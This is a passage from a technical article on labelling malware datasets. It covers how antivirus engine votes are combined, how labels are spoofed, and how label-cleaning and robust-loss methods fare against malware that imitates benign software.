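4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A labeller who flags records at random has αⱼ = βⱼ, so both multipliers equal 1 and their votes have no effect. One careless analyst among several competent ones therefore does little damage, whereas a majority vote would give that analyst the same weight as the others.

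The method assumes that each labeller has one error rate for all malicious records and one for all benign records. It also assumes that labellers err independently given the true label, and that most of them do better than chance. Without the last assumption, it could produce a solution with the two classes swapped.

Mimicry breaks the first two assumptions. Suppose 10,000 records have the same mix as the running example: 9,000 benign records, 700 overt attacks and 300 mimics. Four labellers judge by the same surface features, and each flags 90% of overt attacks, 1% of mimics and 1% of benign records. A fifth labeller, the best of the five, also has a log of what each program did when it ran. It flags 90% of all attacks and 1% of benign records.

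For simplicity, this example starts from the majority label, which is malicious for about 694 overt attacks and benign for nearly everything else, including almost all the mimics. The fifth labeller's 270 correct detections of mimics are therefore counted as false alarms, along with about 90 real ones. The method estimates a false-alarm rate of 3.9% for the fifth labeller and about 1% for the others. As a result, a flag from the fifth labeller multiplies the odds of an attack by about 23, while a flag from any of the other four multiplies them by about 88.

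The fifth labeller flags about 346 records that the other four don't, and 259 of these (75%) are mimics. Dawid–Skene gives each of the 346 a probability below one in 1,000 of being malicious, because each of the four missing flags divides the odds by about ten. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because every round compares the fifth labeller with labels that the other four decided.

Giving the method the correct measured error rates for each class would raise the probability for these records only to about 16%, still far below 75%. The method would still count the four missing flags as four separate pieces of evidence that the record is benign, although all four labellers missed the attack for the same reason.

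A version with three groups instead of two could detect that the fifth labeller often flags records alone. But the votes can't show whether this labeller is catching attacks the others miss or wrongly flagging benign records. This is the earlier problem of two worlds that produce the same data, and resolving it requires evidence other than the votes.

### How antivirus engines vote in practice

To see how real engines behave, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that users had first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had the files rescanned daily for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

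The engines often changed their verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of the changes were brief glitches that reversed the next day. Combining votes removed much of this instability. At t = 1, 41.6% of files had a merged label that changed at some point during the study, compared with 3.1% at t = 2. Labels were less stable again at very high thresholds, with 30.2% of files changing label at t = 40.

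A stable label can still be wrong. Only 1,352 files kept the same verdict from each engine throughout, and every engine called all of them benign. Every engine would also consistently call a perfectly disguised attack benign.

Zhu and colleagues built a test set of 356 files whose true labels they knew. It contained 120 obfuscated variants of known ransomware, 80 obfuscated benign programs and 156 ordinary benign programs. A threshold below 15 engines gave a good balance of precision and recall when the malware was compared with the ordinary benign programs. When it was compared with the obfuscated ones, precision reached 95% only at thresholds between about 45 and 55, which caught about half the malware. Roughly three-quarters of the engines raised false alarms on the obfuscated benign programs, probably because they treated obfuscation as a sign of malice. All the malware came from four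 ransomware programs, so these thresholds may not suit other attacks.

The study also found that engines do not vote independently. Sixteen engines fell into five groups with closely matching verdicts. Any two of the six engines in the largest group gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files. A file could therefore pass a threshold of five votes on what is effectively one opinion. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving such redundant votes less weight. They also point out that Kantchelian and colleagues' learned method for combining engines assumed independence.

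If three of the five labellers always agree because they copy verdicts, their shared verdict is always the majority. The vote then catches 90% of overt attacks instead of the 99.1% calculated earlier, and mislabels 1% of benign records instead of 0.001%. It catches more mimics, 20% instead of 5.8%, but only because the shared verdict alone decides the result.

Groups of engines can also vary with file type. In a 46-day check on 2,071 Android apps, five of the six engines in the largest group still changed their labels together, but several engines that had followed others on Windows files now led them. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these label changes on a far larger collection of files.

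### Why engines agree

Two engines may agree because they are directly linked. One vendor may copy another, license its technology or sell two products built on the same engine. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) tested how much of the agreement such links could explain, using 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 that covered 93 engines.

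They calculated how often each pair of engines gave the same verdict on files that both had scanned, and put the results in a table. They then looked for a pattern in which each engine has one number and the agreement between two engines is the product of their numbers. They subtracted the pattern that explained as much of the table as possible, then searched the remainder for another, and stopped when a new pattern explained less than 0.1% of the table.

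Sixteen patterns together explained about 61% of the agreement. Joyce and colleagues concluded that direct links account for less of it than researchers had assumed, but did not settle what caused the rest. When they repeated the analysis month by month, the patterns explained about 74% on average. The relationships also shifted abruptly. Several engines diverged from the rest in April and May 2011, and a longer disturbance began in July 2014. They recommend checking any training data labelled in those periods and letting each engine's weight change over time.

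These percentages measure agreement, which can be high even when engines are independent. Two independent engines that each detect 90% of a set of malware will agree on 82% of it, since both catch 81% and both miss 1%. The study doesn't establish how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes, which are what matter for voting.

Labellers can also make the same mistakes without any link between them. In the earlier example of five independent labellers and a mix of 70% overt attacks and 30% mimics, each labeller misses 31% of attacks. But if one labeller misses an attack, a second has a 64% chance of missing it too, because a missed attack is more likely to be a mimic. Removing copied engines from the vote would not remove this dependence.

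### Learning how to combine the votes

A researcher can train a model to turn a list of verdicts into a label instead of choosing a threshold by hand. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) did this for Android apps in *Maat*. They wanted a method that would keep working as VirusTotal added and removed engines and as verdicts changed. One app in their paper had no detections in 2013 and 17 in 2018, but the number had dropped six months later.

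Maat is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. Salem and colleagues trained it on scan reports for 24,553 malicious apps and 24,162 benign ones. The simpler of its two versions used only each engine's verdict, with a separate code for engines that had not scanned the app. The other used the verdicts of engines that had been accurate and consistent, along with details such as the report's age, the number of detections and the permissions the app requested.

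Salem and colleagues tested the forests on two sets of 100 apps that they had analysed by hand, using scan reports from July to November 2019. With a few exceptions, forests trained on 2018 reports scored close to the best possible threshold for each date. Thresholds of 10 to 13 engines, tuned on the older training apps, did poorly on apps developed in 2019. They also report that detectors trained on Maat's labels classified new apps better than detectors trained on threshold labels.

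The version with extra details was less reliable. Forests trained on its features from 2019 reports deteriorated noticeably on the 2019 apps, while the version that used only verdicts deteriorated less. The test sets are small, and the 2019 set contained only ten malicious apps, so one or two mistakes could change the result a lot.

For mimics, the bigger limitation is the training data. An app counted as malicious only if at least half of the engines had flagged it and it belonged to a malware family that analysts had examined. It counted as benign only if no engine had ever flagged it. These criteria give fairly clean labels, but they leave out malicious apps that only a few engines recognised. A forest trained on these labels has little chance to learn that a lone detection might be right. In one tree the paper describes, an app with two or fewer detections counts as benign if more than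 24 engines reported on it.

Salem and colleagues describe two malicious apps that show the limits of any such method. The first was a copy of an email app, made by a student on a practical course, that every engine had labelled benign since February 2017. The second was a calculator app that every engine labelled benign until one flagged it in July 2019. No rule based on verdicts alone can separate the first app from a harmless one with the same clean report. A rule could catch the second, but only by accepting that one engine's verdict over all the others.

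The same study also found no fixed set of engines that were always accurate. Between July and November 2019, 12 engines labelled at least 90% of the malicious training apps correctly, while 58 did so for the benign ones. An engine that flags nothing labels every benign app correctly, so a mostly benign test set makes weak labellers look competent. Anyone choosing labellers to find mimics should therefore test them on confirmed mimics.

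### Spoofed votes

A low threshold helps with mimics, but it also makes label spoofing easier. *Trust Under Siege* tested 160 spoofed Android apps on VirusTotal, each a harmless app with a small malicious artefact added. Engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, it also tested 20,284 apps repackaged without the artefact, and no engine flagged any of them. The engines were reacting to the artefact, so all the detections of a spoofed app rested on the same piece of evidence.

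Thirteen detections would meet most of the thresholds in the survey, but not a rule that requires half of the engines. Raising the threshold to half would keep these apps from being labelled malicious, but it would also miss most of the mimics that only a few engines detect, so no single threshold prevents both errors.

The researchers then simulated the effect on detectors, to avoid putting more false records into a public service. They had about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and used 80% for training. In the first experiment, they gave malicious labels to some of the benign training apps. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, recall changed as follows:

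| Detector | No spoofing | 1% of training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |

All three detectors used the same set of app features. The neural network was by far the most fragile, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points at both 0% and 1%. For the other two detectors, the drop at 1% was smaller than the variation between runs. The study's figures only weakly support its claim that 1% is enough to disable various detectors, but they show much clearer damage at 10%.

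The second experiment targeted one harmless app, TikTok. The researchers added altered copies of its features to the training data, all labelled malicious. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, five copies, about 0.015% of the training set, made most of the detectors flag the real app in every run and the neural network flag it in 80% of runs. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

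Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% gave more protection in some cases. Five copies then never succeeded against the support vector machine or the boosted trees, though they usually succeeded against two detectors that used other features. The experiment covered only one target, and its copies existed only as feature values, so it is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could do this with real apps.

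*Trust Under Siege* also tested a defence that compares each record's label with those of similar records. With 100 spoofed copies and a 1% false-positive rate, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs against every detector. The copies resembled one another and all had the same wrong label, so comparing them did not expose the error. At the stricter setting, the defence also reduced one detector's recall on clean data from 66.8% to 18.5%.

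The study suggests that detector developers use features from parts of an app that their detectors currently ignore, to make the artefact visible. Antivirus companies could also keep lists of legitimate developers' digital signatures, which an altered app would no longer match. Looking for nearly identical apps with conflicting labels might help too. The study did not test these measures.

### Labellers who lie selectively

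Antivirus engines are built to label files correctly, but a service that lets the public vote may have attackers among its labellers, as the web mail providers described earlier did. A common defence is to compare each account's votes with the majority and ignore accounts that disagree too often. This catches crude attackers, who vote wrongly on everything.

A more careful attacker votes honestly on almost everything. Suppose the attacker rates 1,000 messages and lies about ten. If the majority is right about all 1,000, the attacker agrees with it 99% of the time. An honest but careless user who gets 5% wrong agrees only 95% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the honest user first.

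Mimicry makes the lies even harder to spot, because the honest majority usually gets mimics wrong too. Suppose two hostile accounts that call every mimic benign join the five honest labellers, who each detect 20% of mimics. A majority of the seven is four votes, so at least four of the five honest labellers must detect a mimic for it to be labelled malicious. The chance that it is labelled malicious falls from 5.8% to 0.7%. The hostile accounts' lies therefore nearly always match the majority verdict, and Dawid–Skene would rate the accounts as reliable.

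Bursztein's recommended limit on small groups of accounts would reduce the damage. A service can also mix in messages whose true labels it already knows. These need to include confirmed mimics, because the hostile accounts label ordinary spam correctly. An honest labeller who detects 20% of mimics has only about a 1% chance of missing 20 in a row, while a hostile account would miss all of them. However, this test cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest labeller who never recognises mimics.

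### When to vote, and what to keep

Majority vote is a sensible way to label a group of records if each labeller is right about most of them and the labellers err for different reasons. Someone has to check both conditions on that group, using labels that did not come from the vote. Overt attacks will often meet the conditions, but attacks that imitate benign behaviour usually won't, and the votes on those are more useful for deciding which records to investigate.

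If the first five labellers judge 300 mimics and 2,700 benign records, the same mix as the shared region in the running example, about 123 mimics and 130 benign records get a flag from exactly one labeller. Majority vote labels all 253 benign, and the merged labels don't show that any labeller disagreed. With the individual verdicts, an analyst could pull out those 253 records and find that almost half are mimics, compared with one in ten in the region as a whole.

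Dataset builders should therefore store every verdict next to any merged label, with the labeller's name, software version and date. They should record a missing verdict separately from a benign one. The version matters because an engine on VirusTotal can differ from the product of the same name. Salem and colleagues ran BitDefender's own Android app on ten malicious apps that its VirusTotal version had missed, and it detected seven.

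With the full record of votes, a builder can recombine them after learning that two engines are copies, or give more weight to a labeller who turns out to recognise mimics. Users can also choose their own thresholds. None of this helps identify the 98 or so mimics that no labeller flagged, because they have the same five benign verdicts as most of the harmless records.

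## Correcting labels from similar records and model predictions

Many datasets have only one label per record, so there are no separate verdicts to recombine. A builder can still compare each label with the labels of similar records or with the prediction of a model trained on other records. These methods take little of an analyst's time, so they suit very large datasets, and they work well in experiments with randomly placed errors. When attackers imitate benign behaviour, however, the labels that disagree with similar records or with the model's prediction are often correct.

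### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The simplest method gives each record the label that most similar records have:

1. Choose a way to measure the distance between two records' features, and an odd number k.
2. For each record, find the k other records nearest to it.
3. Count those neighbours' labels, using the original labels throughout so that the order of the records makes no difference.
4. If more than half of the neighbours have the opposite label, switch the record's label to match theirs.

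A more cautious dataset builder may require a larger majority of similar records before changing a label, or may delete the record instead. The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured, because two unrelated Android apps that share an advertising library may score as more similar than two versions of the same malware. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026), a paper on sorting Android malware into families, attributes the limits of generic cleaning methods to malware's large and complex feature space.

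In the running example, let k = 11 and assume that overt attacks lie close together, away from benign records, while mimics and benign records mix evenly in the shared region. An overt attack's neighbours are then other overt attacks, 95% of which are labelled malicious, so the vote corrects the 35 misses. Outside the shared region, 99% of benign records are labelled benign, so the vote removes the 63 false alarms. In the shared region, only 1.9% of records are labelled malicious. The chance that at least six of a record's eleven neighbours are labelled malicious is about one in 50 million, so the vote labels every record there benign.

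| Group | Records | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overt attacks | 700 | 35 | 0 |
| Mimics | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| Benign, shared region | 2,700 | 27 | 0 |
| Benign, elsewhere | 6,300 | 63 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 395 | 300 |

The vote has relabelled the 30 correctly labelled mimics as benign, so a detector trained on the result has no examples of disguised attacks labelled malicious. Label accuracy still rises from about 96% to 97%, precision from 88.5% to 100%, and recall from 69.5% to 70%. A second round of voting changes nothing, because every label now matches those of its neighbours.

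The vote goes against the mimics for two separate reasons. First, benign records outnumber mimics nine to one in the shared region, so the mimics would be outvoted even if every label were correct. On a perfectly labelled version of this dataset, the same procedure would create 300 errors. Second, nine in ten mimics are labelled benign, so the 30 correct labels would still be outvoted even if better features moved the mimics into a region of their own.

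Lowering the threshold doesn't help either. If one malicious neighbour out of eleven were enough to label a record malicious, the rule would flag about 57 mimics and 514 benign records in the shared region. About one in ten of the flagged records would be a mimic, the same proportion as in the region as a whole.

### Filtering by a vote of classifiers

A builder can also check labels against trained classifiers:

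1. Split the dataset into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside and train several different learning algorithms on the others.
3. Use each trained classifier to predict the labels of the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Remove each record whose label most of the classifiers contradict.

This rotation, called cross-validation, matters because a flexible classifier can memorise the labels it trained on, including the wrong ones, and would then appear to confirm them. A stricter filter removes a record only if all the classifiers contradict its label, which keeps more correct labels but also more wrong ones.

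Using different algorithms helps because a classifier can contradict a correct label when it can't represent the pattern behind it. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) warns of this in its comparison of methods for finding wrong labels. One method uses logistic regression, a linear model, so it flags correct labels that follow a pattern no linear model can represent. A second algorithm without that limitation could override those flags.

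However, algorithms trained on the same labels don't provide independent evidence about whether those labels are right. In the running example, each one is trained on the shared region's 3,000 records, 57 of which are labelled malicious. If its features can't separate those 57 from the rest, it will make the fewest apparent mistakes by predicting benign for the whole region. All the classifiers' predictions then conflict with the same 57 labels, so both the majority filter and the strict one remove the 30 correctly labelled mimics along with 27 false alarms.

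Removing records does less harm here than relabelling them, because it drops the 30 correctly labelled mimics instead of turning them into new errors. If the filter also removes the 35 missed overt attacks and the other 63 false alarms, 9,845 records remain, 270 of them with wrong labels. All 270 are mimics labelled benign, and no correctly labelled mimic remains as a counterexample.

### Confident learning

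Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, uses a model's probabilities as well as its predicted labels. With two classes, it works like this:

1. Use cross-validation to obtain a probability that each record is malicious, from a model that did not train on that record.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The malicious threshold is the average probability of "malicious" among the records labelled malicious. The benign threshold is the average probability of "benign" among the records labelled benign.
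3. Count a record as confidently malicious if its probability of being malicious reaches the malicious threshold, and confidently benign if its probability of being benign reaches the benign one. If it reaches both, use the more probable class. If it reaches neither, leave it out of the count.
4. Make a table of observed labels against confident classes.
5. Remove or relabel the records for which the two disagree.

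Some versions use the table to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong, then remove that many, starting with those the model gives the lowest probability. Setting a separate threshold for each class helps when attacks are rare, because the model may then give even clear attacks modest probabilities, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.9 would miss those attacks.

Suppose that the model in the running example recognises overt attacks but can't tell the shared region from other benign records. It gives overt attacks a probability of 0.95, the observed rate among them. It gives the other 9,300 records the observed rate of malicious labels among those, 120 out of 9,300, or about 0.013. The malicious threshold comes to 0.807 and the benign one to 0.984. Every benign-looking record has a 0.987 probability of being benign, so all of them pass the benign threshold:

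| Observed label | Confidently malicious | Confidently benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 665 | 120 |
| Benign | 35 | 9,180 |

The method flags 155 labels, the same ones that neighbour voting changed. Of these, 120 are malicious labels, made up of 90 false alarms and the 30 correct labels on mimics. The method accepts 9,180 benign labels, including those on all 270 mimics wrongly labelled benign.

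The table also underestimates the noise. It implies that the dataset has 700 malicious records and that the label source missed 5% of them, when the true figures are 1,000 and 30.5%. A builder who used confident learning only to audit the labels would conclude that they needed little correction.

Part of this result would change if the model learned that 1.9% of labels in the shared region are malicious, compared with 1% elsewhere. Records in the shared region would then have a 0.981 probability of being benign, just below the threshold of 0.984, so the method would leave them out of the count. It would flag 98 labels, all of them incorrect, and would not flag the 30 correctly labelled mimics. But the mimics would avoid being flagged by a margin of less than 0.003, which an ordinary error in the model's probabilities could erase.

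The method would not find the 270 wrong labels with either model. It flags a mimic only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.807 of being malicious. Even a model that separated the mimics perfectly would learn a probability of only 0.10 for them, because one in ten has a malicious label.

### Success on random errors

These methods can work well when label errors are random. Arp and colleagues tested confident learning on DREBIN, a widely used Android malware dataset. They flipped a random 9.7% of the training labels, then trained support vector machines separately on the correct, noisy and cleaned labels.

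The cleaning found 84% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. In a dataset of 10,000 records with 970 flipped labels, it would find about 815 of them and wrongly flag about 18 correct ones. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from 0.955 to 0.727 with the flipped labels and rose to 0.933 after cleaning.

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | F1 calculated from precision and recall |
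|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| 9.7% flipped | 0.340 | 0.942 | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Flipped, then cleaned | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.933 | 0.872 |

The last column uses the standard F1 formula, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Its values are lower than the published ones, probably because the published scores are macro averages, the mean of the F1 for malware and the F1 for benign apps. This is an inference, but it fits all three rows if the F1 for benign apps is close to 1.

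Recall, the share of malware the detector caught, fell from 94.2% before cleaning to 85.5% after it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because before cleaning, the detector trained on flipped labels also raised far more false alarms. For every 1,000 malicious apps, it caught 942 and wrongly flagged about 1,830 benign ones.

A fairer comparison is with the detector trained on correct labels. For every 1,000 malicious apps, it raised about 103 false alarms and missed 72 malicious apps. The detector trained on cleaned labels raised about 107 false alarms and missed 145 malicious apps, twice as many, even though the noise was random and cleaning had removed most of the label errors. The experiment doesn't establish which apps it missed or whether they resembled benign ones.

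### Differential Training

In *Differential Training* (2021), Xu, Li and Deng look for wrong labels by tracking a neural network's loss on each app during training. The loss measures how far the network's prediction is from the app's label. Training reduces the average loss over repeated passes through the data, called epochs, but the loss for a wrongly labelled app tends to follow a different course.

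One network alone showed only a small difference, so Xu and colleagues compared two:

1. Draw a small random subset of the training apps.
2. Train one network on the whole set and another, with the same design, on the subset.
3. For each app in the subset, record its loss in every epoch of both networks.
4. Look for apps whose series of losses is an outlier compared with the others, and flip their labels.
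5. Draw a new subset and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

In one experiment, researchers randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 apps. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled apps, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.003 for the network trained on the whole set and 0.010 for the one trained on a subset of 3,000. Combining the two raised it to 0.044. Larger subsets generally gave smaller distances, but a subset that is too small can't train a network properly, so they searched for a size that kept the losses apart and still trained the network well.

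Differential Training reduced the number of wrong labels in three datasets to 12.6%, 17.4% and 35.3% of the original. With about 10% noise, it raised the F-score of SDAC, an Android malware detector, from 89.0% to 97.2%, close to the 97.7% SDAC reached with correct labels. The DREBIN detector's F-score rose from 73.2% to 84.4%, still below the 93.3% that correct labels would have given. Arp and colleagues used the same set-up and reached 0.933 with confident learning.

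To explain the effect, Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that, in an idealised network with infinitely many hidden nodes, the loss falls faster for correctly labelled samples than for randomly labelled ones. Unlike a random label, a mimic's wrong label matches the labels of the benign records around it, so learning from those records probably reduces the mimic's loss too. A mimic's correct label differs from the labels of those records, so its loss should fall slowly. The outlier test would then be more likely to flip the correct label than the wrong one.

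Xu and colleagues' assumptions allow this. They assume that most labels are correct, and argue that if most were wrong, flipping every label would solve the problem. The running example meets this assumption because 96% of its labels are correct, even though 90% of the mimics' labels are wrong.

Xu and colleagues' experiment with 50,000 apps also left out many difficult cases. To be sure of the true labels, they first discarded the apps whose VirusTotal results had changed since August 2016, about 10% of the total. This precaution is sensible in a controlled test, but it removes apps that were hard for the engines to classify.

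### MalWhiteout

In *MalWhiteout* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues first tested several general-purpose methods for cleaning labels on Android apps. Confident learning did best, while Co-Teaching and Decoupling found some of the wrong labels but flagged an unacceptable number of correct ones. They then combined confident learning with a vote of classifiers and a second vote among apps from the same developer.

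Confident learning was then tested with two different malware detectors on a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped at random. It flagged 989 apps with both detectors, and 969 of those (98%) had wrong labels. It flagged another 500 apps with only one of the detectors, and 170 of those (34%) had wrong labels. Accepting only the shared flags would miss about 190 errors, including those 170, while accepting every flag would treat 350 correct labels as wrong.

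MalWhiteout therefore learns how to weigh the detectors:

1. Run three malware detectors with five-fold cross-validation. One uses features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, one uses the possible paths through its code, and one uses the network of calls between its functions.
2. Feed their probabilities into a logistic regression, and apply confident learning to its output.
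3. Group apps by developer, using developer details from app markets or the cryptographic key that signed each app. Ignore generic keys that anyone can use.
4. If more than two-thirds of a developer's apps have the same label, presume that label for all of them and adjust the list of suspected errors.
5. Flip the labels still under suspicion.

The test data contained 5,794 malicious apps, which security experts had identified in published reports and similar sources, and 5,800 apps that no VirusTotal engine had flagged in three scans. Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 5% to 30% of the labels, at the same rate in both classes. At 10% noise, MalWhiteout found 1,130 of 1,160 wrong labels and wrongly flagged 42 correct ones. At 30%, cleaning left 5.16% of labels wrong, and a second pass reduced that to 2.84%. MalWhiteout did better than Differential Training in their tests and ran 70 to 249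 times faster.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic kind of error. They labelled the same apps by VirusTotal votes, so that the errors were malicious apps that too few engines had flagged:

| Engines required | Malicious apps labelled benign | Found by MalWhiteout | Share found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 10 | 137 | 120 | 87.6% |
| 20 | 643 | 417 | 64.9% |

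These shares don't count the correct labels that MalWhiteout flipped by mistake. Even with those included, MalWhiteout reduced the errors by more than half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker than under random noise because the errors were few and all in one class.

This is good evidence that cleaning can recover malware that some engines miss, but weaker evidence about mimics, because the label source was right about most malware. Even with a threshold of 20 engines, the 643 errors were only 11% of the malicious apps, so the missed apps may have had many correctly labelled related apps. The malware also came from cases experts had already recognised.

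The developer vote adds information that the three detectors don't use. An attacker can copy a legitimate app's behaviour but can't sign with its developer's private key. In one group of 18 apps with the same signing key, three were wrongly labelled benign. The vote flagged all three and no correct labels, while the two detectors in the early test each flagged at least one correct label.

Attackers can avoid the vote by using a new key for every app, since a group of one has no majority. Reusing a key is riskier only if the label source recognises most of their apps. If the source recognised only one of an attacker's ten mimics, it would label the other nine benign, and the two-thirds rule would treat the one correct label as an error.

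### Malware too new to recognise

Antivirus engines also miss malicious apps because the apps are new. In *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels on new variants that VirusTotal had missed. They report that MalWhiteout reduces random noise effectively but does worse on these errors.

Their alternative, MalCleanse, estimates how uncertain a neural network is about each app and combines this with anomaly detection, which looks for unusual records without using labels. It treats highly uncertain apps as mislabelled. When 40.61% of the labels were wrong, it found the wrong ones with an F1 of 80.32% and reduced the noise by about 25.25%. If both figures come from the same test, the reduction must be in percentage points for the F1 to be that high, which would leave about 15% of the labels wrong.

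Li and colleagues also report a 40.9% increase in overall F1 over MalWhiteout. If that is a relative increase on the same test, MalWhiteout scored about 57%, far below the 91% to 97% it achieved on randomly flipped labels. The two studies used different data and noise levels, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of newness.

New attack variants and mimics are mislabelled for different reasons, but in both cases the wrong benign labels are concentrated in certain kinds of attack, and cleaning has few correct examples to work from. A new variant may look unlike anything in the training data, so an uncertainty estimate could flag it. But a good mimic looks like thousands of familiar benign records, so a network may be confidently wrong about it. MalCleanse's results therefore don't show that uncertainty would expose mimics. Engines may also start detecting a new variant within months,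 while a disguise that hides the relevant evidence can keep working.

A similar pattern can arise without an attacker disguising anything. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* concerns datasets of software flaws, where code with an undiscovered vulnerability is labelled "safe". A cleaning method that compares this code with similar code will keep the wrong label if the similar code also has undiscovered flaws.

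### Defending against deliberate label flips

Researchers have also proposed neighbour voting as a defence against attackers who change training labels directly. It works best if the attacker scatters the changes. Suppose an attacker can switch 60 of the running example's correctly labelled overt attacks to benign. Choosing them at random raises the share of wrong labels among the 700 overt attacks from 5% to about 14%. A vote among eleven neighbours still leaves only about one of the 700 labels wrong.

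An attacker who knows about the defence would concentrate the flips among similar records. Suppose that 100 of the overt attacks belong to one malware family and lie close together, and that five of them already have benign labels. Sixty more flips make 65 of the 100 labels benign. If each record's neighbours are a random draw from the family, the vote then labels about 85 of the 100 records benign. The defence therefore increases the errors from 65 to about 85, although it corrected almost all of the errors when the same number of flips were scattered.

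The spoofed apps in *Trust Under Siege* defeated a neighbour check in the same way. Like spoofing, mimicry requires no access to the labels, because the label source makes the errors itself. Those errors are concentrated from the start in the attacks that look benign.

### Warning signs

Before accepting a cleaned dataset, a builder should check which labels the method would change and where those records lie. In the running example, neighbour voting changes 120 of the 785 malicious labels (15%) but only 35 of the 9,215 benign ones (0.4%). The changes to malicious labels all fall in regions that look benign. Random false alarms in a mostly benign dataset produce the same imbalance, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that mimics are present.

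Investigating some of the flagged records can show whether their labels are wrong, provided the investigator has evidence beyond the features. All 63 malicious labels flagged outside the shared region are wrong. Of the 57 flagged inside it, 30 belong to real attacks, so a random sample of 20 from those 57 would contain about ten real attacks. If many of the labels a method flags for correction are right, the builder should stop it from changing similar ones.

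A label can be correct even if an outside check doesn't confirm it. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, the labels record whether Google removed an app from its store, and antivirus verdicts serve as an outside check. Most of the removals with suspect labels had no independent confirmation of malware, but Google may remove an app for spam, which no antivirus engine would flag. The study doesn't recommend removing or flipping suspect labels to improve predictions.

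A fall in the detector's recall after cleaning is another warning sign, especially if false alarms haven't fallen enough to explain it. The neighbour check in *Trust Under Siege* caused such a fall in one detector. But overall recall can hide the damage, as in the running example, where the labels' recall rises slightly even though cleaning labels every mimic benign. Builders should measure recall separately on confirmed mimics kept out of the cleaning, because cleaning the test set the same way would label its mimics benign too.

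When no such mimics are available, a builder can let the method change benign labels to malicious but keep every existing malicious label until someone has investigated it. In the running example, this corrects the 35 missed overt attacks and leaves 360 errors, 60 more than full neighbour voting. The total is higher because 90 false alarms remain, which an investigator can still clear, but the 30 correctly labelled mimics also keep their labels.

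## Training on noisy labels without correcting them

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how the detector learns from them. Some of these methods replace a single formula in the training code, and none requires reviewing individual records. But like label cleaning, most rely on the assumption that a label is probably wrong if it conflicts with what the network has learned from similar records.

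### Robust losses

Let u be the probability that a neural network assigns to a record's observed label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log u. It grows without limit as u approaches 0, so a few wrong labels can strongly influence training. Mean absolute error (MAE) is 2(1 − u), which never exceeds 2.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that MAE tolerates random errors. With two classes, a record's loss under the correct label and its loss under the wrong one always add up to 2. If L is the loss under the correct label and the observed label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

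(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L

If η is below one half and the same for every record, the network with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones.

If η varies, each record's loss has its own weight, 1 − 2η. In the running example, the weight is 0.98 for benign records, 0.90 for overt attacks and −0.80 for mimics. Because the weight for mimics is negative, the network lowers its expected training loss by misclassifying them. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for varying noise excludes this case because it requires an error rate below one half for every record. It also requires that some network have zero loss on the correct labels, which is impossible if the classes overlap. If the lowest possible loss is ρ instead of zero, the guarantee weakens to a bound of ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest error rate. If η_max is 45%, the bound is ten times ρ.

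MAE is also hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared the two losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with correct labels. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% accuracy after seven passes through the data. MAE reached at most 38.29% in 2,000 passes. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

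(1 − u^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is MAE apart from a constant factor. The losses differ in how strongly each label pulls on the network's prediction. The pull is 1/u for cross-entropy, u^(q−1) for the compromise and constant for MAE. Suppose the network gives every record in the running example's shared region a 0.019 probability of being malicious, which matches the observed labels there. The total pulls are then:

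| Loss | Pull of the 57 malicious labels | Pull of the 2,943 benign labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 187 | 2,960 |
| MAE | 57 | 2,943 |

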